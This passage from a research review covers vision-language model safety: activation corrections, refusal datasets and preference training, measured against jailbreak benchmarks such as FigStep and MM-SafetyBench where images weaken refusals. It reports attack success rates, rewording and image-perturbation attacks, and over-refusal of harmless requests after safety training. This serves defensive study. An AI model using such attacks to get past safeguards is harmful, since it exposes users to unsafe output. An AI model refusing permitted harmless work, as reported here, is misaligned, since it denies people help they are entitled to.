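Taking the dot product of both sides with s gives h_new · s = h(caption) · s. The corrected activation therefore has the same component along s as the caption's activation, and it keeps everything else the image contributed. The test is well targeted because s comes from text, not from successful image attacks.

CMRM, Liu and colleagues' correction, removes the general effect of having an image, whatever the image shows. At full strength it computes

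h_new = h(image) + h(text alone) − h(text, blank image)

When the input image is blank, the first and last terms cancel and only the text activation remains. The low rate of unsafe answers on blank images, 1.2%, is therefore nearly guaranteed by how the correction is defined. The result on VLSafe's real images is more informative. The rate there fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, even though the correction contained no information about what the images showed.

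Other teams later tested both corrections. Every row in the table is for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the rows from Yang and colleagues are for its LoRA version. HADES is a set of 750 harmful text requests, each paired with several kinds of image.

| Correction | Tested by | Test | Harmful answers before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftDC | Zou and colleagues | FigStep | 62.4% → 8.5% |
| ShiftDC | Zou and colleagues | MM-SafetyBench, picture and typed text | 70.5% → 43.6% |
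| ShiftDC | Wei and colleagues | MM-SafetyBench, picture and typed text | 81.4% → 45.7% |
| ShiftDC | Wei and colleagues | HADES, picture and typed text | 84.9% → 72.9% |
| CMRM | Liu and colleagues | VLSafe | 61.5% → 3.2% |
| CMRM | Wei and colleagues | HADES, picture and typed text | 84.9% → 74.5% |
| CMRM | Yang and colleagues | FigStep | 59.0% → 62.8% |
| CMRM | Yang and colleagues | Average of seven tests | 50.4% → 45.2% |

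The teams used different judges, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Even so, the corrections clearly work much better on some tests than on others. For ShiftDC, this is likely because Wei and colleagues followed the original procedure and took the harmful examples for s from MM-SafetyBench, so the direction may partly encode what is typical of that test. Their results also warrant some caution because they were testing methods that compete with their own.

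CMRM's side effects are disputed. Liu and colleagues report small losses of ability, such as a drop from 79.2 to 77.3 on one test of conversation about images. When Wei and colleagues tested CMRM, the score on MM-Vet fell from 32.1 to 15.3, so lost ability may account for part of the drop in harmful answers.

ShiftDC gives better causal evidence that the shift contributes to lost refusals in LLaVA-type models, because it alters one component and barely affected ordinary scores in Zou and colleagues' tests. But it may do more than restore lost refusals. On typographic images from MM-SafetyBench, the corrected LLaVA had an ASR of 39.7%, lower than the 49.2% for the same requests as plain text. Captions may make refusal more likely, or the correction may add a push toward refusal that the original model lacked.

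One useful control is to push the activations equally hard in a random direction. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used this control and another with shuffled labels to study harmless questions that an image cannot answer. They also point out that a direction can influence a model's answers without being the only mechanism that produces them in the unmodified model. The same caution applies to all steering results on harmful requests.

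### Shrinking the gap during pretraining

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the gap instead of correcting for it. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty while the projector learns from image-caption pairs:

L = L_caption + α · mean ‖v − t‖²

Here v is an image token, t is a text token from the same pair, and the mean is taken over all combinations of the two. The team then did ordinary visual instruction tuning without safety data.

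If the gap matters, a model trained this way should refuse more often, and it did, slightly. The average rate of unsafe answers from the LoRA-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. The largest improvement was on real photographs paired with HADES requests, from 68.3% to 52.0%. On FigStep the rate barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%. ShareGPT4V, a similar model with better captions in its training data, improved from 39.5% to 30.6%.

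ReGap manipulates the supposed cause directly, which makes it stronger evidence than a correlation across finished models. However, the penalty also changes what the projector passes on. Accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, fell from 58.2% to 55.6%, so some of the safety gain could come from slightly poorer vision. Distance alone also doesn't quite explain the results, because applying the penalty to the last layer instead of the input made the model slightly less safe on one of two HADES image sets.

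For comparison, Vicuna-7B, LLaVA's original backbone, gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of the requests when they were presented as text. ReGap removed less than a sixth of the difference between LLaVA and Vicuna. Not all of that difference is due to the modality gap, because LLaVA, unlike Vicuna, had been through visual training.

### Do refusal directions from text work on images?

If image inputs simply lay in an unrelated region, a direction computed from text should not distinguish safe images from unsafe ones. D'Incà and colleagues tested this by amplifying the component of the activations along r while models captioned both kinds of image. At most layers, Gemma3-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL 3.5-8B then refused more of the unsafe images than the safe ones, with refusals of unsafe images peaking at layers 31, 16 and 19 respectively. But the signal was badly mixed with something else, since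 at layer 10 of Gemma3 the same treatment made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images.

The team suspected that every image adds a common offset to the activations. They estimated this offset by averaging the activations for randomly colored images, then subtracted it. After that, the activations for unsafe images leaned toward refusal and those for safe images toward acceptance.

Their full method, MARS, checks whether the centered activation has a positive component along r. If so, it pushes the activation in the direction of r by the activation's distance to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused requests and one for accepted requests. The size of the push doesn't depend on the size of the component, so MARS in effect uses the text direction as a yes-or-no detector and then forces a refusal.

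The direction works fairly well as a detector. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 14.2% to 78.5% on unsafe images and from 0.1% to 2.2% on safe ones. Gemma3's rose from 18.2% to 43.3% on unsafe images and from 0.1% to 1.3% on safe ones. Without the centering step, Molmo2-8B refused 99.2% of safe images.

This is good evidence that some safety information has the same form for images as for text. It is much weaker evidence about why the models answered, because strong enough steering can make a model refuse almost regardless of the reason it answered. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its method, CR-VLM, takes a steering vector from image-and-text inputs followed by a forced refusal such as "Sorry", and trains a small network to make VLMs refuse whole school subjects. Without a safeguard for permitted subjects, the steered model also refused 97% of questions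 on those subjects. These questions were harmless, so the steering created new refusals rather than restoring suppressed ones.

### Forgetting, missed content and unfamiliar inputs

Forgetting during visual training can't explain a difference between two inputs to the same finished model. For the same set of requests, the total loss of safety splits into two parts:

total = (VLM on text − backbone on text) + (VLM with image − VLM on text)

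Forgetting can directly account for the first part. Zou and colleagues cite studies that found this part to be minimal, but Lee, Kim and colleagues measured large rises in text ASR, so its size probably depends on the model and the test. Experiments on activation shifts concern the second part. Forgetting may also contribute to the second part if it leaves refusals too weak to carry over to images.

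Another possibility is that the model doesn't detect the harmful content. Zou and colleagues' classifier results seem to support this, but in the attacks they studied, the harm is often only in the picture. Wei and colleagues kept the harmful words in the text and added an image. In the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, their classifiers almost perfectly distinguished harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm but still fails to refuse.

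Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The harmless requests came from a different dataset from the harmful ones, so a classifier could partly succeed by telling the datasets apart. The team also counted safety warnings in harmful answers by searching for phrases such as "it is essential to", but in the paper's example of a harmful answer, that phrase introduces advice on avoiding detection.

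The interventions are more convincing. Pushing activations along d made LLaVA answer between 67.7% and 80.1% of the harmful requests it had refused. This shows only that d controls refusal, which is expected because d was computed from refused and answered requests. But the team also removed only the shift along d that the image had added, returning the activation to its text-only position along that direction. ASR on HADES fell from 84.9% to 12.4%, with almost no change in ordinary ability. This supports the claim that images cause harmful answers by shifting activations along d.

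When the harmful content was only in the image, the same correction cut LLaVA's ASR from 67.0% to 35.3%, though it brought the ASR of two other models below 10%. LLaVA may still fail on some of these requests because it misses the harmful content in the image.

Finally, images may weaken refusal only because they are unfamiliar input. On VLSafe, LLaVA's unsafe rate was 56.9% with blank images and 57.2% with noisy ones, nearly as high as with the original images. Since those images were irrelevant to the requests, most of the effect must have come from having an image at all. Content mattered on HADES, whose pictures relate to the harm. Wei and colleagues found that pure noise raised ASR least and that clearer pictures raised it more. If unfamiliarity were the only cause, noise should have raised ASR more than clear pictures did, because it is further from LLaVA's training data.

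A direct test would use unusual text, such as a rare language or an odd encoding, that moves activations as far as an image does. If refusals weakened equally, the effect would not be specific to images. Any explanation based on this shift in activations must also account for why a blank image can make a VLM with safety training refuse more often.

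## Training trials with image-and-text refusal datasets

Zong and colleagues released VLGuard, a set of image-and-text refusals, in 2024. The merging and blank-image experiments used it, and it is also a common baseline for newer refusal datasets.

### Building VLGuard

The team took 2,000 training images from five existing collections: 900 Flickr photographs labeled private or public, 600 memes, 300 pictures of things such as weapons and cigarettes, and 200 clickbait or deceptive advertisements. They used another 1,000 images from the same collections for testing.

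GPT-4V received each image with the same long prompt and first classified the image as harmful or safe. For a harmful image, it wrote one question or instruction about the image and a refusal that explained the problem. For a safe image, it wrote an ordinary question with an answer, and a second question that OpenAI's usage policy would forbid, with a refusal. For a photograph of a woman watching a musician, the ordinary question asks what her expression suggests, and the forbidden one asks for personal details about the people shown.

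Each safe image appears once with an answer and once with a refusal, so a model has to take the question into account to learn both. The harmful images are never paired with a harmless question, so a model could learn to refuse those from the image alone.

The 2,000 images yield about 3,000 question-answer pairs. The paper's main text lists 977 harmful and 1,023 safe images, but its appendix reverses these numbers. The appendix's subcategories add up to 1,023 harmful images, so that version is probably right. Either way, about a third of the pairs are ordinary questions with helpful answers.

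### Post-hoc and mixed training

Zong and colleagues trained on VLGuard together with ordinary examples. If S is the set of VLGuard pairs and H the set of retained helpful examples, the loss is

L(θ) = −λ · mean over S of log p_θ(answer | image, question) − (1 − λ) · mean over H of log p_θ(answer | image, question)

Here λ is the share of training examples that come from S. The first term covers the safety data, and the second covers the ordinary answers.

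In post-hoc training, developers fine-tune a finished VLM on VLGuard. The team added 5,000 examples from the model's original training data, which puts λ at about 0.38. Post-hoc training of LLaVA-1.5-7B took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. In mixed training, developers add VLGuard to the full visual instruction-tuning data and rerun that whole stage. For LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard makes up about 0.3% of the combined data. Outsiders cannot use mixed training when a model's developers have not released the original data, as with Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5.

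The second term was necessary. After training on VLGuard alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 41.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 91.2% before training. Adding the 5,000 helpful examples raised this to 80.8%. Text-only helpful examples worked about as well, at 81.1%.

### VLGuard's results in 2024

Both kinds of training made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse nearly all the tested harmful requests that included images. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs), measured by string matching.

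| Test | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VLGuard, harmful question about a safe image | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| VLGuard, harmful image | 72.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| AdvBench text, with an instruction to begin agreeably | 78.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% |

MiniGPT-v2 improved less. It still answered 12.4% of the requests about harmful images after post-hoc training and 10.2% after mixed training.

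The team also varied the number of VLGuard images from 100 to 2,000 while keeping the helpful data fixed. A small number was enough to make the model refuse plainly worded harmful text. The model kept getting better at resisting the instruction to begin agreeably as they added more images.

One trial tested an unfamiliar kind of harm by training a model on 500 VLGuard images, with everything related to privacy removed. The model still refused all the privacy-related requests about harmful images in the test set, so it had not just memorized a list of forbidden topics. But because harmful images in VLGuard always come with a refusal, it may have learned to refuse requests about any image that looked like the harmful ones, whatever the topic.

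These results do not hold against determined attackers. An automated black-box attack, which kept rewording text requests in search of one that worked, succeeded on 20% of requests after mixed training and 34% after post-hoc training, down from 62%. White-box attacks on the image also made the trained models more toxic again. Training on text-only refusals barely improved safety on images.

### Was the cost really almost zero?

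In 2024, training on refusal datasets appeared to do little harm to a model's general performance. After post-hoc training with LoRA, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on two visual question answering tests rose slightly, from 61.4 to 62.8. But both tests use one image per question, so they don't show whether the training affected performance on questions with several images.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (ICLR 2026) tested VLGuard on newer models and harder tasks. On MMT-Bench questions with several images, Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 62.9% to 45.8% after post-hoc training, while InternVL2.5-8B lost only two points. Part of Qwen2-VL's drop may be because this version of post-hoc training left out the 5,000 extra helpful examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 50.5% to 37.4% on the same test after mixed training, which keeps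 all the original data.

The team found that most of the failed answers began with "I'm sorry". They attributed this to VLGuard's refusals, which mostly open that way, and proposed that the model had learned to apologize when it saw an image. The high refusal rate on blank images fits this explanation.

To test this, the researchers kept VLGuard's images and questions but replaced its 2,000 refusals with answers written by a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B. These answers first reason about why the request is unsafe and then respond safely. Qwen2-VL-7B trained on them scored 61.8% on MMT-Bench, close to its original score. The version trained on the old refusals came from a different team, so this comparison is not fully controlled. When the researchers trained both versions of InternVL2.5-8B themselves with the same settings, the new answers improved ability by a point or less on each of three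 tests. The benefit was large again for MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Its score on MMStar, a test of visual understanding, fell from 69.8% to 49.1% with the old refusals but only to 66.5% with the new answers.

Both training sets behind the MiMo result included written reasoning before the answer. Putting reasoning before a stock refusal did not prevent most of the damage, so the form of the final answer seems to matter as well.

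### The Multi-Image Safety dataset

The same team argues that earlier datasets teach models to associate particular visual elements with danger, but not to reason about what an image implies for a request. Their alternative, the Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS), has about 4,000 training examples, each with two images and a question that connects them. Images of a camera and a bedroom, for instance, are harmless separately but together may suggest illegal surveillance.

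They built MIS in four steps:

1. Language models and VLMs extracted unsafe elements from seven existing safety datasets.
2. Qwen2.5-72B wrote a harmful question involving two objects, replaced their names with phrases such as "the object in the first image", and softened the remaining wording.
3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the two pictures, and InternVL2.5-78B revised the image prompts for a second round.
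4. Human reviewers and GPT-4o removed poor examples. They put questions whose wording still showed harmful intent into the training set and neutral ones into the test set.

InternVL2.5-78B wrote the training answers. The team instructed it to describe both images, work out the danger and then give a safe response. Without this instruction, the model has an ASR of 85.7% on the easier part of the MIS test, so the safety in the labels comes largely from the instruction. Training teaches the smaller model to behave as if that instruction were always there. A prompt asking Qwen2-VL-7B to assess safety before answering reduced its ASR only from 90.0% to 70.6%, while training on MIS reduced it to 1.7%.

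For InternVL2.5-8B, training on MIS with 500 ordinary examples cut the attack success rate from 80.1% to 0.2% on the easier part of the test and from 84.5% to 0.2% on the harder part, where neither image shows anything dangerous. Average accuracy on five tests of ordinary ability rose by 0.83 points. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* attributes this gain to better visual reasoning, but the gain was only 0.06 points without the 500 ordinary examples, which suggests that those examples produced most of it. Safety training on MIS therefore seems to have done almost no harm to the model's ordinary ability, but there is little sign that it made the model more capable.

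The drop in attack success rate (ASR) also did not depend on the reasoning in the training answers. When the team had GPT-4o rewrite those answers to begin with "I'm sorry", ASR on the MIS test fell to zero. The reasoning mainly helped the model stay willing to answer harmless questions.

### Safety data for reasoning models

Training a VLM to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers can weaken its refusals. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several VLMs trained this way with their base models. LLaVA-CoT's ASR on FigStep was 84.8%, compared with 55.8% for its base model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Across three attack tests, ASR rose by an average of about 11.5 points.

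The team's remedy is a dataset called TiS, which contains 4,394 examples drawn from VLGuard and from SPA-VL, a set of ranked answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning using a description of the image, the question, the original answer and a safety rule for that kind of request. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the descriptions because DeepSeek-R1 can't process images. Another model and human reviewers removed reasoning that conflicted with the answer and changed mentions of a "caption" to "image".

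This method needs few resources, but DeepSeek-R1 can only reason about dangers that the description mentions. It also has the answer in advance, so its reasoning may just justify that answer. *SafeCoT* (2025) proposes a simpler way to generate safety reasoning for VLMs, partly to reduce over-refusal.

The following table compares these datasets, though the FigStep judges and ability tests differ between teams.

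| Training data | Size | Source of the safe answers | Model | FigStep ASR | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, post-hoc with LoRA | About 3,000 pairs, plus 5,000 helpful | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.4% → 0.0% | 61.4 → 62.8 |
| VLGuard with new answers | About 3,000 pairs | InternVL2.5-78B | InternVL2.5-8B | 38.8% → 0.6% | 60.5 → 58.5 |
| MIS | About 4,000, plus 500 helpful | InternVL2.5-78B | InternVL2.5-8B | 38.8% → 0.6% | 60.5 → 61.3 |
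| TiS | 4,394 | VLGuard and SPA-VL, with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Onevision | 72.2% → 15.8% | Not reported |
| TiS | 4,394 | VLGuard and SPA-VL, with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | LLaVA-CoT | 84.8% → 12.2% | Not reported |

The lack of ability scores for TiS is a serious gap, given what VLGuard did to Qwen2-VL.

To see how much the reasoning contributed, Lou and colleagues removed it and trained on the answers alone. FigStep ASR was 20.8% for R1-Onevision and 28.6% for LLaVA-CoT. The answers produced most of the improvement, and including the reasoning lowered ASR by a further useful amount, especially for LLaVA-CoT. On MM-SafetyBench, training on the answers alone worked slightly better than training on the full data.

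In the same experiments, VLGuard did far worse than in 2024. FigStep ASR was still 36.6% for R1-Onevision and 62.6% for LLaVA-CoT after training. Reasoning models may be harder to repair with short refusals. But Lou and colleagues also trained much more lightly, with half as many passes over the data as Zong and colleagues and one-twentieth of their learning rate for LoRA on LLaVA. Lou and colleagues' results rank the datasets under one set of conditions and do not show that VLGuard's earlier results were wrong.

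Safe reasoning did not always lead to a safe answer. After TiS training, R1-Onevision gave harmful answers to 15.8% of FigStep requests, and in nearly all of these cases the judge rated the reasoning as safe. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a larger mismatch in VisionReasoner, a model that writes its reasoning before answering. On one test set, its reasoning supported refusal in about two thirds of cases, but the model refused in fewer than 1%. Developers therefore have to check the answers separately, even if the reasoning looks sound.

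### Harmless images with harmless text

The hardest requests for these datasets combine a harmless image with harmless text that are unsafe together. In one case from SIUO, a test set of 167 such combinations, the image shows a large pile of hamburgers. The user plans to eat them all within 24 hours on a live stream and wants an advertising slogan. MSSBench pairs the same harmless question with two images, only one of which makes the situation unsafe, and the model should warn the user in that case and help in the other.

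On SIUO, InternVL2.5-8B's share of safe answers rose from 24.9% to 71.3% after training on MIS. TiS raised R1-Onevision's share from 17.3% to 71.3%. But SIUO contains no safe counterparts, so a model can do well by refusing too much. Training on the version of MIS with "I'm sorry" answers gave 68.3%.

MSSBench exposes this problem. The table shows how often different versions of InternVL2.5-8B responded correctly. The last column is the average of the two before it, and a model that always helped or always refused would average 50%.

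| Training data | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| VLGuard | 63.3% | 60.3% | 61.8% |
| VLGuard with new answers | 88.3% | 35.4% | 61.9% |
| MIS with "I'm sorry" answers | 43.7% | 72.7% | 58.2% |
| MIS | 87.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% |

Rewriting VLGuard's answers left the average almost unchanged. The model became much more willing to help in both kinds of situation, but hardly better at telling them apart. MIS did only slightly better. These results are weak support for the claim that training with written reasoning teaches models to recognize danger in context.

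The scores for safe situations may be somewhat too low because MSSBench's usual judge can mark a helpful answer wrong for including a safety warning. It did this when a model gave tennis tips for a child and added advice about protective gear. Lou and colleagues replaced this judge with three human annotators.

The training data may be part of the problem. MIS uses neutral questions only in its test set, so the model never trains on fully harmless wording that becomes dangerous only with the images. MIS also has no matching safe version of each dangerous combination. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) describes making such counterparts by replacing the text inside harmful images with positive phrases that suit the pictures. After annotators reviewed the results, 971 benign examples remained. These should help, although a model could still learn to tell cheerful words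 from unpleasant ones without considering how they relate to the picture.

### Training and test data from one pipeline

VLGuard's training and test images come from the same collections, and GPT-4V wrote the questions for both with the same prompt. The near-zero rates on its test set may therefore show only that the model learned VLGuard's typical look and wording.

The shared pipeline also affects the measure of helpfulness. GPT-4V wrote both the training answers and the test's reference answers, and judged which answers were better. After mixed training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's win rate against GPT-4V's answers rose from 18.8% to 20.8%, which may only mean that it had picked up some of GPT-4V's style. Three human evaluators compared 30 pairs of answers without knowing their source, and preferred the models with and without mixed training equally often.

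The MIS results give a rough idea of how much scores can be inflated when training and test data come from the same pipeline. After training on MIS, InternVL2.5-8B's failure rate on the dataset's own test fell from about 80% to almost zero, but the model still missed 60% of the unsafe situations in MSSBench. Its good results on MM-SafetyBench are not fully independent either, because MIS drew some of its unsafe elements from that test set.

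Training trials with refusal datasets are useful for comparing versions of a dataset. If the images and questions stay the same and only the answers change, a difference in results is probably due to the answers, though it may not hold on other tests. A trial can also rule out a method, since training that fails on data like its training data is unlikely to work elsewhere.

A different team created FigStep, and VLGuard doesn't use its images, so the fall from 90.4% to zero is better evidence than any result on VLGuard's own test. But FigStep always uses the same layout and typed prompt, so a model could reach zero by refusing anything in that format. Researchers could check this by keeping the layout and prompt but using a harmless title, such as one for a packing list, and seeing whether the model fills in the list.

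## Training trials with ranked pairs of answers

Each request in a refusal dataset such as VLGuard comes with one answer for the model to imitate. Preference training uses two answers, with one marked as better. The better answer can be a refusal, a warning, or advice on a legal way to reach the same goal. But the model can learn only from the difference between the two answers, which may have little to do with the image.

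### The DPO loss

DPO trains on the pairs directly. Let x be the image and question, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β · [log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As in the penalty for drifting, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the fixed reference model, usually a copy from before preference training. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. At the start, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is about 0.69.

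Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about seven times as likely as it was, and the rejected answer about one-twentieth as likely. The log-ratios differ by 5, so with β at 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47.

The loss compares the model's probabilities with those of the reference model, so it rewards changes in probability rather than preferences the model already had. The loss also flattens as the margin grows, which limits how far the model drifts. A smaller β lets the model move further before the loss flattens.

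The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one also give a loss of 0.47, although the preferred answer has become less likely. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, found that the preferred answer often becomes less likely when DPO is applied to VLMs. They added a second term to the loss, −log σ(β · log-ratio of the preferred answer), which is 0.60 for a log-ratio of +2 and 0.74 for −1. The problem could be serious in safety training, because if the safe and harmful answers both become less likely, other answers that nobody has labeled must become more likely.

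The older alternative to direct preference optimization (DPO) is to train a reward model on the pairs and then use reinforcement learning, in which the VLM writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Neither this method nor standard DPO attacks the model during training, whereas adversary-aware DPO does so by perturbing the image's pixels.

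### SPA-VL

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-VL*, built a preference dataset that several later trials use. Its roughly 100,000 examples cover 53 kinds of harm, and each has an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Twelve VLMs wrote the answers, which gives the pairs some variety. GPT-4V, rather than humans, ranked the answers, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*.

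*SPA-VL* trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on the pairs with both DPO and PPO, and reports large improvements in harmlessness and helpfulness with little effect on core abilities. It also varies the amount of data from 100 to 90,000 pairs, and models trained on more pairs are generally safer.

More pairs may not teach a model much about images, however. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave SPA-VL's harmful questions to Qwen2-VL-7B with and without their images. The attack success rate (ASR) was 10.8% with the images and 4.0% without them. On their own dataset, BeaverTails-V, the figures were 27.6% and 3.6%. They conclude that SPA-VL's images contribute little to the harm. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are less clear, because the images raised ASR by nearly the same amount on both datasets (18.8 points on SPA-VL and 21.6 on BeaverTails-V).

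### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

A single ranking combines judgments of helpfulness and safety. If one answer is detailed but risky and the other is a curt refusal, the label depends on how the annotator weighs the two qualities, and the model gets no information about which one decided it. For BeaverTails-V, Ji and colleagues therefore ranked each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety.

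The researchers searched for images with keywords from GPT-4 and had a VLM write eight prompts for each image, about 32,000 in total. For each prompt, they picked one answer at random from those of five models and paired it with the answer least similar to it. They also mixed in refusals from another model at a rate of 4%. Safety scores run from −3 to 3. A bare refusal gets 0 or 1, and an answer that adds warnings and guidance gets 2 or 3. The paper's title mentions "human feedback", but GPT-4o seems to have done much of the ranking.

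The team trained two scoring models. The reward model R scores helpfulness, and the cost model C scores harm, with positive values for unsafe answers. The VLM then has to solve a constrained problem:

maximize the average of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0

In practice, the team turns the constraint into a penalty whose weight λ changes during training:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)

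J_R and J_C are the average reward and cost of the model's answers. After each step, λ changes by α · (J_C − b), where α is a step size and b is the allowed cost. If α is 0.1, b is 0 and the average cost is 2, λ rises by 0.2 and training penalizes harmful answers more heavily. When the average cost falls below b, λ falls. The team also capped λ because training could collapse without a cap.

The original constraint applies to every answer, but J_C is an average, so many safe answers could offset a few very harmful ones.

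Adjusting λ during training worked much better than fixing it. With a fixed λ, Qwen2-VL-7B's results depended heavily on the chosen value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When λ was adjusted, the model's answers beat the original model's about 70% of the time on both qualities, whatever its starting value.

The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model chose the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time, while the cost model's accuracy was 54.5%, barely better than guessing. With 15,000 pairs, the cost model reached 79.3%, and doubling that number of pairs added only about one point.

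GPT-4o evaluated the finished VLMs by comparing their answers with those of the original model, which has a win rate of 50% by definition. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with Safe RLHF-V won 57.9% of comparisons on safety and 77.0% on helpfulness. On VLGuard, it won 85.2% on safety and 79.3% on helpfulness.

DPO on the safety labels alone made the same model safer than Safe RLHF-V did on all five test sets, with 79.3% on BeaverTails-V and 91.0% on VLGuard. But LLaVA-1.6-7B trained this way won only 43.1% of helpfulness comparisons on MM-SafetyBench, while Safe RLHF-V won 70.4%. Separate labels seem to have given Safe RLHF-V a better balance of safety and helpfulness, though not the greatest possible safety.

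In these runs, DPO and PPO used the same safety labels, and neither was consistently better, even across two closely related models. On BeaverTails-V, PPO produced the safer LLaVA-1.5-7B (95.7% against 79.3%), while DPO produced the safer LLaVA-1.6-7B (75.8% against 59.4%).

The paper's headline gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness appear to be relative to the 50% baseline, which would mean a win rate of about two thirds on each. A win rate can't be converted into an ASR, because an answer can be safer than the original and still be harmful.

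### Learning the preference without the image

Wang and colleagues tested whether DPO uses images at all. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two models scored about the same on MMHalBench, which tests whether a model invents things that an image does not show. The model trained without images may have done slightly better.

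This can happen because the DPO loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whatever the reason. If preferred answers tend to be more cautious or better written, the model can learn to favor that style from the text alone. From safety data, it could learn to refuse whenever a question contains certain words, and researchers have since found such shortcuts in SPA-VL.

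The team's method, mDPO, adds pairs in which only the image differs. The question q and the preferred answer y_w stay the same, while m_w is the original image and m_l is a random crop of less than a fifth of it:

L_image = −log σ(β · [log(π_θ(y_w | m_w, q) / π_ref(y_w | m_w, q)) − log(π_θ(y_w | m_l, q) / π_ref(y_w | m_l, q))])

A model that ignores images gives y_w the same probability in both terms, so the two values of π_θ cancel. It can reduce this loss only by making y_w more likely with the full image than with the crop, not by changing how it handles the text.

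Bunny's score on MMHalBench rose from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 with ordinary DPO and to 2.96 with mDPO. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the score from 2.19 to 2.14, while mDPO raised it to 2.39. More data did not consistently help ordinary DPO. However, on another test, Bunny mentioned fewer of the objects that were actually in the images after training (67.4%, down from 75.6%).

All of these tests concern hallucination. They are good evidence that ordinary DPO can fail to use images, but they do not show that mDPO would make refusals depend on what an image contains. A random crop may also be too crude for that purpose, because it could remove the dangerous object or leave it in.

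### Modality cheating and Blind Preference Optimization

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in safety. They took ten harmful instructions that a VLM had handled correctly and replaced the images with harmless ones. In one, the user asks how to transport "these items" from the Mexican border to the United States. The model should refuse when the image shows drugs, but it also failed to help when the image showed a suitcase. Its pass rate on the ten harmless versions was 50 percentage points lower than on the originals. The team calls this "modality cheating", because the wording misleads the model into ignoring the image. The ten examples show that this happens but are too few to estimate how often.

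Their preference dataset, MMSafe-PO, is built from text conversations in which people had ranked the answers. The team identified a person, place or other named thing in each instruction, found a picture of it, and had Qwen-VL-Chat rewrite the instruction without the name. For instance, a question about cooking with tomatoes and eggs becomes one about "the food in the image". After strict filtering, 5,667 of the 44,849 examples remained, including 275 for testing.

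This keeps real human judgments, which SPA-VL lacks. But the people who made them ranked answers to text, without seeing any image. In many pairs the preferred answer would probably be better whatever the image showed, and DPO can neglect the image in such cases.

Blind Preference Optimization (BPO) is the proposed remedy. The team removes the image, lets the original model answer the text alone, and treats this "blind" answer y_b as a second rejected answer. If r(y) stands for β times the log-ratio of answer y, the loss is

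L_BPO = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) − log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_b))

The team trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO and with BPO on the same examples. Higher is better in the first row of the table, and lower is better in the others. HarmEval is a test set from SPA-VL.

| Test | Original | DPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSafe-PO, safe answers | 61.5% | 82.2% | 89.1% |
| HarmEval, unsafe answers | 44.2% | 28.3% | 7.6% |
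| MM-SafetyBench ASR, text only | 77.1% | 75.6% | 58.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench ASR, related picture | 45.4% | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench ASR, typed text in image | 71.5% | 60.7% | 63.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench ASR, picture and typed text | 72.1% | 62.0% | 63.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a 45.0% improvement on MMSafe-PO. This is a relative figure, and the absolute gain is 27.6 percentage points. Ordinary DPO accounts for 20.7 of those points, and the remaining 6.9 amount to 19 more safe answers out of 275.

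BPO clearly beat DPO on HarmEval, but the MM-SafetyBench results do not fit the explanation that BPO makes the model attend more to images. BPO's average on MM-SafetyBench was four points better than DPO's, but that lead came entirely from the text-only version. DPO did slightly better on both versions with typed text in the image.

One possible reason is that a blind answer differs from the preferred one in many ways besides its use of the image. LLaVA generated the blind answer, while the preferred one came from another dataset, so the model can lower the loss by moving away from LLaVA's usual style. It can learn to do this from the text alone, a shortcut that mDPO's image pairs are designed to prevent. Some blind answers may also be good refusals, which the training then discourages.

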